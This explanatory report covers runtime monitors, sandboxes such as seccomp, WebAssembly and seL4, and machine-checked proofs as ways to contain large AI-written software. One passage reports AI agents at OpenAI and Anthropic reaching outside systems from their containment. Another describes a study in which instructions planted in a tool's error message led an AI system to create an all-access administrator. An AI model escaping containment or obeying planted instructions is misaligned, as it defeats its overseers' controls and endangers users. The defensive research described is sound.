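All these figures assume that the brakes reach full strength immediately and that the monitor measures the distance exactly. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², a takeover at 43.2 metres could end in a crash at about 33 km/h. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees no longer hold when a real machine differs significantly from its mathematical model. Engineers can design for a wet road, but the monitor then takes over at 53.5 metres on dry days too.

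### Checking the backup's plan as the machine runs

The original architecture needs a backup that engineers have proved safe in advance, and for machines with complicated physics there is no direct method for designing one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement. In their version, both controllers may be faulty. The monitor always holds a plan, which is a list of commands ending in something the machine can safely do forever, such as standing still at the side of the road. At each step:

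1. The large program proposes its next command.
2. The backup controller draws up a plan that begins with this command.
3. The monitor simulates the whole plan and checks that every state along the way is safe, and that the ending will stay safe.
4. If the plan passes, it replaces the one the monitor holds. If it fails, or if the check takes too long, the monitor keeps the old plan.
5. The monitor carries out the next command in the plan it now holds.

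Mehmood and colleagues prove two theorems about this procedure. The safety theorem shows that the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers produce, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one, because only another safe plan can replace the current one. A monitor that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, so they prove a second one, the transparency theorem. It shows that the large program's commands always go through if the program proposes only commands from which recovery is possible, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

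In a simulation of the design, twelve robots crossed a circle to the opposite side, and the monitor rejected the proposed commands ten times. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, against a limit of 1.7.

In simulations of F-16 fighter jets, the backup consisted of neural networks that compress the rules of a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, this system by itself let two pass within 175 feet of each other, well under the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. With the monitor, which was set to a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet. With 15 aircraft, the original system was again unsafe, while the monitor kept them at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

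These results show that a monitor can make a safe system out of two unreliable controllers, but only by relying on its own simulation of the machine. The F-16 model has 16 variables for each aircraft, and reviewers would have to check its equations as well as the switching logic. The simulation also has to be fast enough. On a laptop, it ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If the laptop simulated 15 aircraft one after another, a one-minute plan would take about 16 seconds to check, but the experiment required a new decision every two seconds. A late check doesn't endanger the aircraft, because the old plan stays in force, but the large program would seldom be in control.

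### NASA's machine-checked proofs

"Runtime assurance" is the usual name for Simplex and its relatives. At the US space agency, NASA, Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, wrote out the Simplex pattern in PVS, a program that helps people construct mathematical proofs and checks every step. They proved a general rule that reduces the safety of the whole system to three statements, which engineers then have to prove for their own machine:

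- At the start, the safety requirement holds, and either the monitor's condition for leaving the large program in control holds or the backup can handle the present state.
- While the large program is in control, the safety requirement continues to hold. If the monitor's condition fails, the machine is in a state that the backup can handle.
- From any such state, the backup maintains the safety requirement for as long as it runs.

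These statements assume nothing about the large program except limits on what it can physically do. In the example of a car approaching a wall, the proof's only assumption about the controller is a maximum acceleration, so it would apply equally to a neural network or a million lines of AI-written code.

While constructing the proof, Slagel and colleagues discovered that the time between checks had to stay below a maximum. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, they extended the work to drones that follow a leader, avoid an oncoming aircraft or stay inside a circular area, and the proofs again revealed limits on the time between checks. They also added a rule for safely returning control to the large program. Their proofs concern mathematical models of vehicles and do not address the many difficulties of using runtime assurance in an industrial system.

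### The F-16's protection against hitting the ground

The US Air Force has used such a system on F-16s since late 2014, called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Here the unverified controller is the pilot. Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path from its position and motion and compares the path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't act, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot, who can also override it.

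Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A monitor that could only warn would not have saved the student, who could not respond to the cockpit warning or to the instructor shouting three times over the radio. Auto GCAS took control and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

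The F-16 already had six warning systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. They often sounded too early, and pilots learned to ignore them or switched them off. A programme manager told the magazine that all six had left the accident rate per flight hour unchanged.

The designers of Auto GCAS therefore made a rule against needless interventions. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Pilots must be able to fly low, fire weapons and keep close formation without the system taking over. The abstract of *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks avoiding a nuisance warning above recovering the aircraft. Putting the system's main purpose last makes sense because pilots may switch off a system that interferes, and then it can't protect them. To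 avoid interfering, the system must wait until almost the last moment, which requires an accurate model of the aircraft and an accurate map. In tests that ended in 2010, the system pulled up 1,670 times on 103 flights without a failure.

Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft by December 2026, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch, quoted in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Lockheed Martin helped develop the system, and its undated web page, *Auto GCAS*, gives the same totals. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The Air Force had expected the system to save ten lives and more than 14 aircraft over the remaining service life of its F-16s, so it has already saved more lives than predicted.

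These counts come from organisations that built the system, and they include only its successes. They don't show how many F-16s flew into the ground despite it, or how often it pulled up for no reason. They are still good evidence that a simple backup can rescue a complex machine from a controller that has stopped working. But the conditions are favourable, because the ground doesn't move, the designers have a map of it, and a single manoeuvre deals with most of the danger.

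### What separation earns under industry standards

Industrial plants have long relied on a simpler backup, which shuts the process down. Suppose a chemical plant's ordinary control system keeps a tank about 60% full. A separate shutdown system, with its own level sensor, logic and valve, closes the inlet if the level passes 90%. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for process plants, place most of their requirements on the shutdown system. At "safety integrity level 2", it may fail at most about once in a hundred times the plant needs it, and at level 3, once in a thousand. The plant's owners can count the ordinary control system as reducing risk by at most a factor of ten, unless its makers also follow the standard.

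When software combines safety functions with other functions, IEC 61508 also requires engineers to treat all of it as safety software unless they can show that the parts are sufficiently independent. This rule makes the trusted-base argument an industrial requirement. If a transfer check were buried inside the payments service, the company would have to treat the whole million lines as safety software.

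American nuclear regulations require a similar separation. If part of a reactor's control system fails, the protection system that shuts the reactor down must remain intact. Canada's CANDU reactors have two separate shutdown systems, one that drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core and one that injects a neutron-absorbing liquid.

In aviation, a separate monitor can reduce the work required for the software it monitors. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, assigns levels from A to E according to the worst effect a failure could have, with A for catastrophes. Suppose a wrong command from the flight guidance program could crash the aircraft, but losing the program would only give the crew more work. With a suitable monitor, the program needs only the level that matches the effect of losing it. The monitor is assigned the higher level, and its developers must show that it detects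 the relevant faults and that whatever makes the program dangerous cannot also disable the monitor. Sha describes a comparable arrangement under the previous edition of the standard, in which guidance software at Level C steers an autopilot at Level A.

This credit has limits for AI-written software because Level C still requires source code reviews. A company that moved a million-line program from Level A to Level C would still have to review a million lines. Level D is the first level that drops most of those reviews.

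ASTM F3269, a 2021 standard practice for aircraft, is closest to the proposal for AI-written code. It describes how to put a monitor and recovery functions around a "complex function" that engineers cannot assure by conventional means.

None of these standards has specific rules for code written by an AI system. DO-178C dates from 2011 and the second edition of IEC 61508 from 2010, and their requirements apply whoever wrote the software. Under the aviation rules, if a tool could introduce an error into the software, engineers must either qualify the tool or verify its output. A language model that can answer the same request differently each time would be hard to qualify, so engineers would have to verify the code it writes. IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at level 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, discusses using AI to develop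 safety functions and using conventional safety functions for equipment that AI controls. It gives guidance but sets no requirements.

In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), one practitioner said that assurance methods were two, three or four steps behind what companies were already deploying. Another, who works in telecommunications, wanted one AI system to generate the code and a different one to generate the guardrails around it, just as a developer should not be the only person to test their own work.

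### Conventionally built guards around AI

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue for trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler guards, some of them conventional software that people fully understand and can assure to a high standard. Commercial aviation allows a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours, and a single aircraft would need more than 100,000 years to fly that long. They reason that tests alone can't establish such a rate, so engineers also need to understand thoroughly how each critical component works inside, and nobody understands a large neural network that well.

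*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) argues that attention has moved from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" and should move back. The paper is about systems with AI components. AI-written code is different, because each line is ordinary code that a programmer can understand. The argument still applies to a million-line program, because people can't understand all of it together, whoever wrote it.

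*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) applies the same principle to a vehicle whose sensor uses machine learning. The guards must detect when the vehicle might leave its permitted operating range, and the monitor must then bring it back. The designers kept machine learning out of the guards because it might make their behaviour impossible to verify, and because the guards need higher assurance than the sensor.

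But the guards in that example still depend on a sensor that uses machine learning. In the braking example, the monitor needs the distance to the wall. If a neural network estimates that distance from camera images and misses the wall, the car will crash even though the monitor's arithmetic is correct. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this problem in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024). A system needs an accurate model of its surroundings to act safely, but self-driving cars build that model with machine learning, and they say nobody can assure its accuracy. A radar that only measures the distance to the nearest object would be easier to verify, but the car might brake for a plastic bag.

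Auto GCAS avoids most of this difficulty because its map is made before the flight. The payments monitor can also have trustworthy data if the bank sends its records directly to the monitor. For robots and vehicles that operate around people, the monitor's picture of its surroundings may be harder to verify than all its rules.

### When there is nothing safe to fall back to

Much ordinary software has no safe fallback comparable to a car stopping at the side of the road. If a hospital's records system shuts down, doctors can't see which drugs a patient is allergic to. A simple backup might show the most recent saved copy of each record, but that copy could be missing an allergy that a nurse entered an hour ago.

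The payments company could write a small backup program that pays standard orders with a fixed fee and leaves refunds and foreign currencies to staff. The backup would have to take over before the large program corrupted the accounts, because even a correct backup will pay wrong amounts if it starts from wrong balances. Sha's requirement that faults not corrupt the backup therefore applies to its data too. The accounts follow no law of physics, so the monitor has no equivalent of a braking formula for calculating how close they are to an unrecoverable state.

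Physical danger also tends to build up over time. The car has to cross the last 43 metres before it hits the wall, but a transfer to a fraudster or an email containing a customer's medical history can do irreversible harm in one step. A monitor for such actions has to approve or block each one before it happens.

Engineers can sometimes create a recoverable region by making actions reversible for a while. An email program can hold each message for a minute before sending it, and a storage service can keep deleted files for 30 days. The payments company could tell its bank to wait a day before making any transfer above €1,000. Staff would then have time to cancel a wrong payment, but every shop owed more than €1,000 would get its money a day later.

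## Sandboxes that take powers away from the large program

A sandbox limits what a program can reach, so it doesn't need a test for bad transfers, as a gatekeeper does, or a test for whether the machine can still recover, as the monitor that switches to a backup controller does. If the payments service has no connection to the internet, it can't send shoppers' bank details to a stranger, and nobody has to write a rule about which messages look suspicious. The service also can't reach any file, device or secret outside the sandbox, including ones the company never thought to protect.

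Like a gatekeeper, a sandbox doesn't have to change when AI systems rewrite the large program. But engineers have to decide what the program can still access, and they have to trust the code that enforces those limits. Depending on the design, that code can be about ten thousand lines or tens of millions.

### Filtering requests to the operating system

An ordinary computer already confines programs to some extent. Each running program is a process with its own memory, and the hardware stops it from accessing the memory of other processes. To open a file or send data over a network, the process has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. Most programs need only some of the system calls the kernel offers.

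On Linux, developers can block system calls that a program doesn't need with a mechanism called seccomp. *SysComb* (Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues, 2026) sets out to improve it. The kernel runs a small filter at every system call and allows the call only if its number, and sometimes a simple argument, is on a list. New processes that the program starts inherit the filter, and the program can tighten it but never loosen it. The filter doesn't examine text such as a file name, because the program could change the text between the check and the call. It can therefore stop a program from opening files altogether, but limiting the program to particular files requires file permissions or some other control.

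Rossi and colleagues say that most applications start with a filter that allows too many system calls, and that developers rarely tighten it, partly because they don't know which calls their software makes. They would know even less about a million lines that nobody has read. SysComb therefore runs a program's tests, records which calls the program makes in each phase, and then enforces a separate list of permitted calls for each phase. For nine widely used server programs, this cut the number of permitted calls by an average of 48% while the program waited for connections and by 22% while it served a request. The narrower filter also gave better protection against 17 of 45 recent kernel flaws that attackers exploit through particular system calls.

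The tests covered only about 79% of the programs' code on average. A filter learned this way could block a legitimate call that the tests never triggered, perhaps one that the payments service makes only at the end of the tax year.

Writing a filter by hand is also difficult. In *Playing in the Sandbox* (2025), seven developers with seccomp experience were asked to sandbox the same program, and each arrived at a different solution. *Threadbox* (2025) reports that some participants in a seccomp study allowed more system calls than their program needed.

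Even a perfect filter leaves the whole kernel in the trusted base, because every permitted call runs kernel code. Heiser (2026) writes in *seL4* that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and that a public list of vulnerabilities shows about ten critical exploits a year for Linux.

### Keeping a program inside its own memory

Switching between processes takes time, so engineers sometimes want to run untrusted code inside the same process as the program that uses it. Software fault isolation makes this possible by restricting the machine instructions that the untrusted code may contain. Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025), in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, describe a version for Arm processors called Lightweight Fault Isolation:

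1. The sandbox occupies four gigabytes of memory, and all its addresses have the same upper half.
2. Before the code reads or writes memory, an added instruction replaces the upper half of the address with the sandbox's own.
3. Before the code runs at all, a verifier checks every instruction against a list of permitted ones and rejects the code if it finds any other.

Suppose the sandbox's addresses all begin with 7, and a bug makes the code try to read address 9-120, where the surrounding program stores a password. The added instruction changes the 9 to a 7, so the code reads address 7-120 in its own memory instead. This prevents it from reading the password, although the value it gets will probably be meaningless.

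The verifier rejects the compiler's mistakes, so people have to trust the verifier but not the compiler that adds these instructions. Earlier versions of the verifier permitted some instructions that changed the processor's registers in ways the developers had not expected. Sotoudeh and Yedidia therefore proved the verifier correct. They wrote a condition, about 20 lines long, that should hold throughout the run. They then went through all 4.3 billion possible instructions and picked out the ones the verifier accepts. For each of these, an automatic prover checked that if the condition holds before the instruction runs, no access outside the sandbox succeeds, and afterwards either the condition still holds or the code has stopped. The guarantee therefore extends to any sequence of accepted instructions, much as Ammann's traffic-light rule had to hold for every sequence of operations.

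The proof took about 20 hours on a 160-core computer for each of two versions, and it found no bugs in the current verifier. The proof relies on a mathematical model of the processor and doesn't cover the runtime, which carries out the code's requests to send network packets or draw on the screen. A mistake in the runtime could still let the code do something forbidden.

*Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (2025) traces the technique from 1993 through Native Client, which Google built into its browser, to its replacement, WebAssembly. WebAssembly is an instruction set for an imaginary processor, and a runtime on the real computer translates or interprets it. The runtime checks value types before the program starts and memory bounds while it runs, as *Self-Hosted WebAssembly Runtime for Runtime-Neutral Checkpoint/Restore in Edge-Cloud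 Continuum* (2026) explains. A WebAssembly program can affect the outside world only through functions that its host supplies, so it can't send anything over the network unless the host supplies a function for that. Sotoudeh and Yedidia object that the entire interpreter or compiler then belongs to the trusted base.

How much WebAssembly slows a program depends heavily on the hardware. *Accelerating QUIC Encryption in WebAssembly Using WASM-SIMD* (2026) cites measurements in which fast runtimes ran numerical test programs within 20% of their normal time on Intel-type processors and within 35% on Arm ones. In *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026), a set of numerical tests took 23.6% longer on Linux. The slowdown is far larger on very small devices. In *WebAssembly on Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2025), one runtime took 11 times as long as ordinary code to sort 100 numbers on one device,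 and another took 48 times as long on a different device. These tests measure computation, but a payments service spends much of its time exchanging messages. Every message has to pass through the runtime, which may copy the data an extra time.

A sandbox can also seem fast because its protection is incomplete. An earlier study had reported that memory tags, a hardware feature of some Arm processors, made WebAssembly sandboxes faster. *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* (2026) found that the study's compiler had tagged the memory a program received at startup but not the memory it requested later. In the new measurements, some test programs took up to 3.65 times as long.

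### Virtual machines and a kernel with a proof

A virtual machine gives the large program a simulated computer with its own operating system. If the program takes over that operating system, it controls only the simulated computer. A hypervisor is the software that divides the real hardware among virtual machines and keeps them apart. Small virtual machines leave out most of a full computer's simulated devices, because the code for each device might contain a flaw that lets the program escape. People have to trust the hypervisor, the remaining device code, and any ordinary operating system that the hypervisor runs on.

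A separation kernel reduces this trusted base further. It keeps programs apart, controls which of them may communicate, and does little else. Other usual parts of an operating system, such as disk and network software, run outside it as ordinary confined programs. Small size alone doesn't make such a kernel safe. Heiser notes critical vulnerabilities in three commercial systems built around small kernels.

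seL4, which Heiser helped to create, has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code and a mathematical proof that the code does what its specification requires. The first proof covered 8,500 lines. It took 11 person-years, not counting tools that the team could reuse, and ran to 200,000 lines that a computer checked. The collection of proofs has since grown to well over a million lines. Further proofs show that seL4 can stop one program from reading or changing another's data without permission. For some processors, yet another proof connects the C code to the finished machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

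The proofs still assume that the hardware works and that the start-up code and a small amount of assembly code are correct. They don't rule out timing leaks, where the time one program takes can reveal information to another. As of March 2026, they covered only one processor core at a time and didn't yet cover the mechanism that limits how much processor time a program may use.

seL4 is also hard to build on. It has no file system and no device drivers, and Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". Most successful projects had help from its creators or hired several graduates of their university. Newer systems built on top of seL4 supply the missing parts, and the Chinese carmaker NIO has used it in electric cars since 2024.

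### Capabilities, or permissions that a program must hold

On most operating systems, a program can name any file, and the system then checks whether the program may use it. This causes trouble when one program acts for another. Suppose the payments company has a report writer that may save files anywhere. The payments service, which may not change the list of approved payees, requests a sales report and names that list as the file to save it to. The report writer is allowed to change the list, so it overwrites it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

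A capability is a permission that identifies one object, such as a file or a communication channel, and specifies what its holder may do with it. The kernel keeps the capabilities, so a program can't forge one. To get its report saved, the payments service would have to hand over a capability for the destination file. It has none for the payee list, so it can't ask for the report to be saved there. A program can pass on a weaker version of a capability, for example one that allows reading but not writing, and the owner can cancel it later.

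seL4 controls all access this way. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a proof that no program on seL4 can ever gain more power than a suitable access policy predicts. Somebody must still hand out the right capabilities at the start. Even a moderately complicated system has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one wrong entry could break the isolation. seL4's developers therefore built a tool that generates the entries from a diagram of the system, together with a proof that they match it.

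The designs overlap because seL4 uses capabilities and can run virtual machines. WebAssembly's percentages in the table come from numerical tests on full-size processors. Most of the other entries in that column describe where the overhead arises.

| Design | What people have to trust | Slowdown | Known ways to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process with a system-call filter | The entire kernel and the filter | A check at every system call | Kernel flaws behind permitted calls; filters that allow too much |
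| Lightweight Fault Isolation | The verifier (proved), the runtime (not proved) and the hardware | "Very low", according to its developers | Permitted instructions with unexpected effects |
| WebAssembly | The interpreter or compiler, and the functions the host supplies | About 20–35%; 11 to 48 times as long in tests on small devices | Runtime bugs, such as memory left without protection |
| Small virtual machine | The hypervisor, its device code and anything beneath it | Extra work for devices and for messages between machines | Flaws in the hypervisor or device code |
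| seL4 | About 10,000–12,000 lines (mostly proved), start-up code and hardware | No loss of real-time performance in helicopter trials | Hardware faults, timing leaks, wrong configuration |
| Capabilities in general | The kernel or hardware that enforces them | Depends on that kernel or hardware | Giving a program more capabilities than it needs |

### Attacking a helicopter from the inside

Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird is a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself. DARPA, a research agency of the US military, used it to test seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The helicopter has two main computers. The flight computer controls its motion, and the mission computer communicates with the ground and runs the camera. The mission computer originally ran 87,000 lines of Boeing's code on Linux. DARPA hired professional attackers, known as the Red Team, to test the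 helicopter's security. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that they compromised the original software within an hour. They could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked.

Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the mission computer in stages. They began by running all its existing software in one virtual machine on seL4. This step alone added no security, because an attacker who got in could still reach all of the software, but it let the engineers divide the software among several virtual machines with narrow channels between them. They then rewrote the most critical parts, including encryption and communication with the ground, as small programs that ran directly on seL4. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux in its own virtual machine. It could send data only to the program that managed the mission,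 which checked what it received.

DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the Red Team had six weeks to break into the new version from outside and failed. DARPA then gave the team full control of the camera's virtual machine, along with all the code and documentation, but they couldn't get out of the virtual machine or disrupt anything else. The teams repeated the test in flight with pilots on board. A rogue USB device failed to spread a virus from the data-logging software to the rest of the mission computer, and malicious camera software failed to change the helicopter's route and send it into forbidden airspace.

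Failed attacks don't prove a system secure, as Anderson warned, but these trials supplemented the kernel's proof by testing parts that it didn't cover. Only an informal argument linked the proofs to the security of the whole helicopter, so DARPA overstates the result when it says the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay inside the camera's partition. The flight computer ran a commercial operating system without a proof, and it depended on the mission computer for protection. Most of the accounts come from people who took part. Even so, the attackers had far more access than an outsider would normally get, and the same helicopter had been easy to take over before the change.

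The most useful result for AI-written software may be that the camera software didn't have to be correct. Nobody had to prove it correct, and the engineers expected it to contain vulnerabilities. Collins Aerospace (2025) has since run an existing drone mission program, unmodified, in a virtual machine on seL4, and the program completed a surveillance mission in simulation.

The helicopter is not protected against orders from authorised users. Cofer and colleagues assumed that these users may give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that the HACMS check on incoming commands catches only malformed messages, so a properly formed order to fly into a hillside would pass.

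### Openings and permitted harm

A sandbox can fail because its isolation mechanism has a flaw or because somebody has configured it to allow too much access. In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems from environments meant to contain them, according to OpenAI's August incident report and Anthropic's disclosure of July 30. Proving the kernel correct can rule out many flaws in the isolation mechanism, but it doesn't show whether engineers have connected the sandbox to the wrong network.

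A program can also do harm without leaving its sandbox. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) studied AI systems that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting them to outside tools such as databases. In the newer arrangement it examined, the AI system writes a short program that calls the tools it needs, and this program runs in a sandbox. The researchers built a database of people and the doors they may open, then put misleading text or data into the tool server's responses.

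In one test, a user asked which people could open door C, and the program returned those who couldn't. In another, it looked up the doors of someone other than the person the user had named. In the most serious case, instructions planted in an error message led the AI system to write a program that created a new administrator with access to everything. The sandbox allowed all of this because a program that manages door permissions needs the power to read records and add users.

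The researchers designed these attacks as demonstrations and didn't measure how often such attacks happen in practice. They used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI has since replaced, and newer models may follow planted instructions less often. But a sandbox that lets programs add administrators will let a harmful program do so, whichever model wrote it. Felendler and colleagues added checks on the code before it ran and a separate language model to examine the results. These blocked every attack in the study, although the team didn't test them against attackers who knew about the defences.

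A gatekeeper could have refused to create an administrator without a person's approval. The mistaken answers about doors would be harder to catch, because the records were genuine and only the selection was wrong.

### The payments service in its sandbox

The payments company could put its million-line service in a virtual machine with four openings:

- It can read and write its own database of orders.
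- It can receive exchange rates from one supplier.
- It can email statements to the shops' registered addresses.
- It can send transfer requests to the gatekeeper.

The service has no connection to the bank or the wider internet. It can't reach the signing key or change the list of approved payees. If borrowed code inside the service tried to send shoppers' names to an unknown server, the gatekeeper's rules wouldn't stop it, because they cover only transfers, but the sandbox would give it no route to that server.

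Suppose a bug adds a zero to a payout. The sandbox lets the request through, because the company can't pay anyone if it blocks payout requests. The sandbox has no information about what the shop is owed, so the company still needs the gatekeeper to compare the amount with the bank's record. The gatekeeper in turn relies on the sandbox to keep the signing key out of the service's reach.

Some harm would get past both. The service could email one shop's sales figures to a competitor that also uses the company, because the address would be registered and no money would move. The company could reduce this danger by dividing the large program, as Boeing did, and preparing each shop's statement in a separate compartment that can read only that shop's orders and write only to that shop's address. But the AI systems that wrote the service may have mixed the shops' data together throughout the code,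 in which case somebody would have to redesign the service before dividing it.

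## Proving the large program correct and trusting only a proof checker

A mathematical proof could rule out the leak that the sandbox and the gatekeeper both miss, where the payments service emails one shop's sales figures to a competitor. The proof would show that, whatever orders come in, each statement contains only the receiving shop's orders. It could also show that every shop gets paid, which a gatekeeper can't ensure.

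Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most software, as the 11 person-years spent on seL4 suggest. Some researchers now want AI systems to write the proof along with the program. People would review only the specification and the proof checker, a small program that verifies each step of the proof. Unlike a monitor, which operates while the large program runs, the checker finishes before the large program starts.

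### Code that arrives with its own proof

In the 1990s, an operating system that ran a stranger's code inside its kernel had to trust the author or slow the code down with constant checks. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that the author send a proof of safety along with the code. They called this proof-carrying code. Suppose the code sorts network packets, each at least 64 bytes long:

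1. The operating system's developers publish a safety policy. In this case, the code may read only bytes inside the packet.
2. The author compiles the code, which reads byte 12 of each packet. If the code has loops, the author adds notes about what stays true each time round.
3. A tool called a verification-condition generator goes through the machine instructions and produces a formula. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy. Here it is: for every packet length *n* ≥ 64, 0 ≤ 12 < *n*.
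4. The author proves the formula and attaches the proof. Since 12 is less than 64 and 64 is at most *n*, 12 is less than *n*.
5. The operating system generates the formula again from the code it has received, and checks that the attached proof establishes exactly this formula.
6. If the proof passes, the code runs at full speed without further checks.

Generating the formula again protects against tampering. If somebody changes the 12 to 70 in transit, the formula is false for a 64-byte packet, so no valid proof of it can exist. If the 12 becomes 20, the code is still safe, but the operating system rejects it because the old proof is for the formula with 12.

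The host doesn't need to know who wrote the code or how they found the proof. Necula stresses in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the host can validate the proof quickly, without cryptography or outside help. An AI system can write both the code and the proof, because the checker will reject a faulty proof. The trusted base still includes the policy, the formula generator, the proof checker and the hardware.

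### A kernel that other people can rebuild

Lean is a programming language in which people can also write proofs. In February 2026, its chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, argued in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that AI-written software should come with proofs that a proof checker's kernel can check. The kernel is the checker's trusted core and is a few thousand lines long. Relying on these proofs does not require trusting the AI system, its search methods or the people guiding it.

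De Moura also wants independent programmers to reimplement the kernel in other languages to check the same proofs. A false proof that one kernel accepts because of a bug would then still have to pass the others. He insists on keeping verification separate from the company that sells the AI system, because a company that supplies both has a conflict of interest. The checker should be open source, and no single vendor should control it.

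Many existing tools instead use an automatic solver that returns only success or failure. De Moura objects that these results often break when the solver changes or when somebody rewords a specification without changing its meaning. He has an interest in Lean's success, but his point about separation applies to any proof system.

Even with a sound kernel, an AI system could make the theorem easier to prove or assume what it was supposed to prove. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, therefore accept a proof only if the theorem is byte-for-byte identical to the one they set and the proof relies on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Somebody has to review the program that makes these checks, but it can be short.

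The physicist Max Tegmark goes further in *Provably Safe AI* (2025), where he suggests not deploying the most powerful neural networks at all. People would instead use them to discover methods and write those methods out as ordinary software that is proved correct, which he calls "vericoding". He compares finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, but says that checking one is easy and that 300 lines of Python are enough to do it.

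His group is trying this on the messaging app Signal, whose protocol and Rust code it wants to verify. In slides from June 2026, the Lean FRO (2026), which develops Lean, describes the work as a joint "moonshot" with Signal and Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation.

### What became of Britain's gatekeeper programme

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark, extends the idea from programs to AI systems that act in the world. The proposal has three parts: a mathematical model of the world the system affects, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The world model for a program that compresses files can be little more than a description of the computer, but the model for a program that runs a power grid would need to cover weather, equipment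 and demand.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, put £59 million into a programme based on this work, directed by Dalrymple. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified gatekeeper. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for specialised machine learning and redirected the money to proof tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

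In May 2026 the new director, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely and that the programme would concentrate on cybersecurity first. ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of projects on physical systems, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. It now funds teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team attacks the results. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. By mid-November 2026, ARIA had not named the winners of the first call.

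ARIA's programme no longer plans the large demonstrations on physical systems that would have tested the more ambitious proposal. ARIA attributed the change to the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, not to a discovery that proofs don't work.

### How often AI systems succeed

Published success rates range from under 7% to 100%, largely because the tests involve different tasks. The easiest task is to restore missing hints in a program that somebody has already proved correct. Tegmark says the success rate on DafnyBench, a collection of 782 such programs in the language Dafny, rose from 68% to 96% in a year. The 96% counts a program as solved if any of several models solved it. The best single model solved 89.2%, according to *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025). Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, have since reached 92.7% with a system that makes repeated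 attempts.

Other tests supply the specification and require either a full proof or both the program and the proof. *VeriContest* (2026) uses about a thousand small Rust programs from programming competitions. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is harder because agents must fill in 43 projects with many interdependent parts.

| Task | Date | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore proof hints in 782 Dafny programs | June 2026 | 92.7% | Breen and colleagues |
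| Prove given Rust code against a given specification, one attempt | May 2026 | 13.82% | *VeriContest* |
| The same task in Lean, with up to 40 checks per theorem | October 2026 | All 1,325 theorems | Serbanuta and colleagues |
| Write code and proof from a given specification | November 2025 | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust, 27% in Lean | Tegmark |
| Write code and proof for 250 harder competition problems | June 2026 | 56.4% | Breen and colleagues |
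| Write code and proofs for 43 whole projects | August 2026 | 27 completed; 87.3% of single requirements proved | Ye and colleagues |
| Write specification, code and proof from plain English, one attempt | May 2026 | 6.76% | *VeriContest* |

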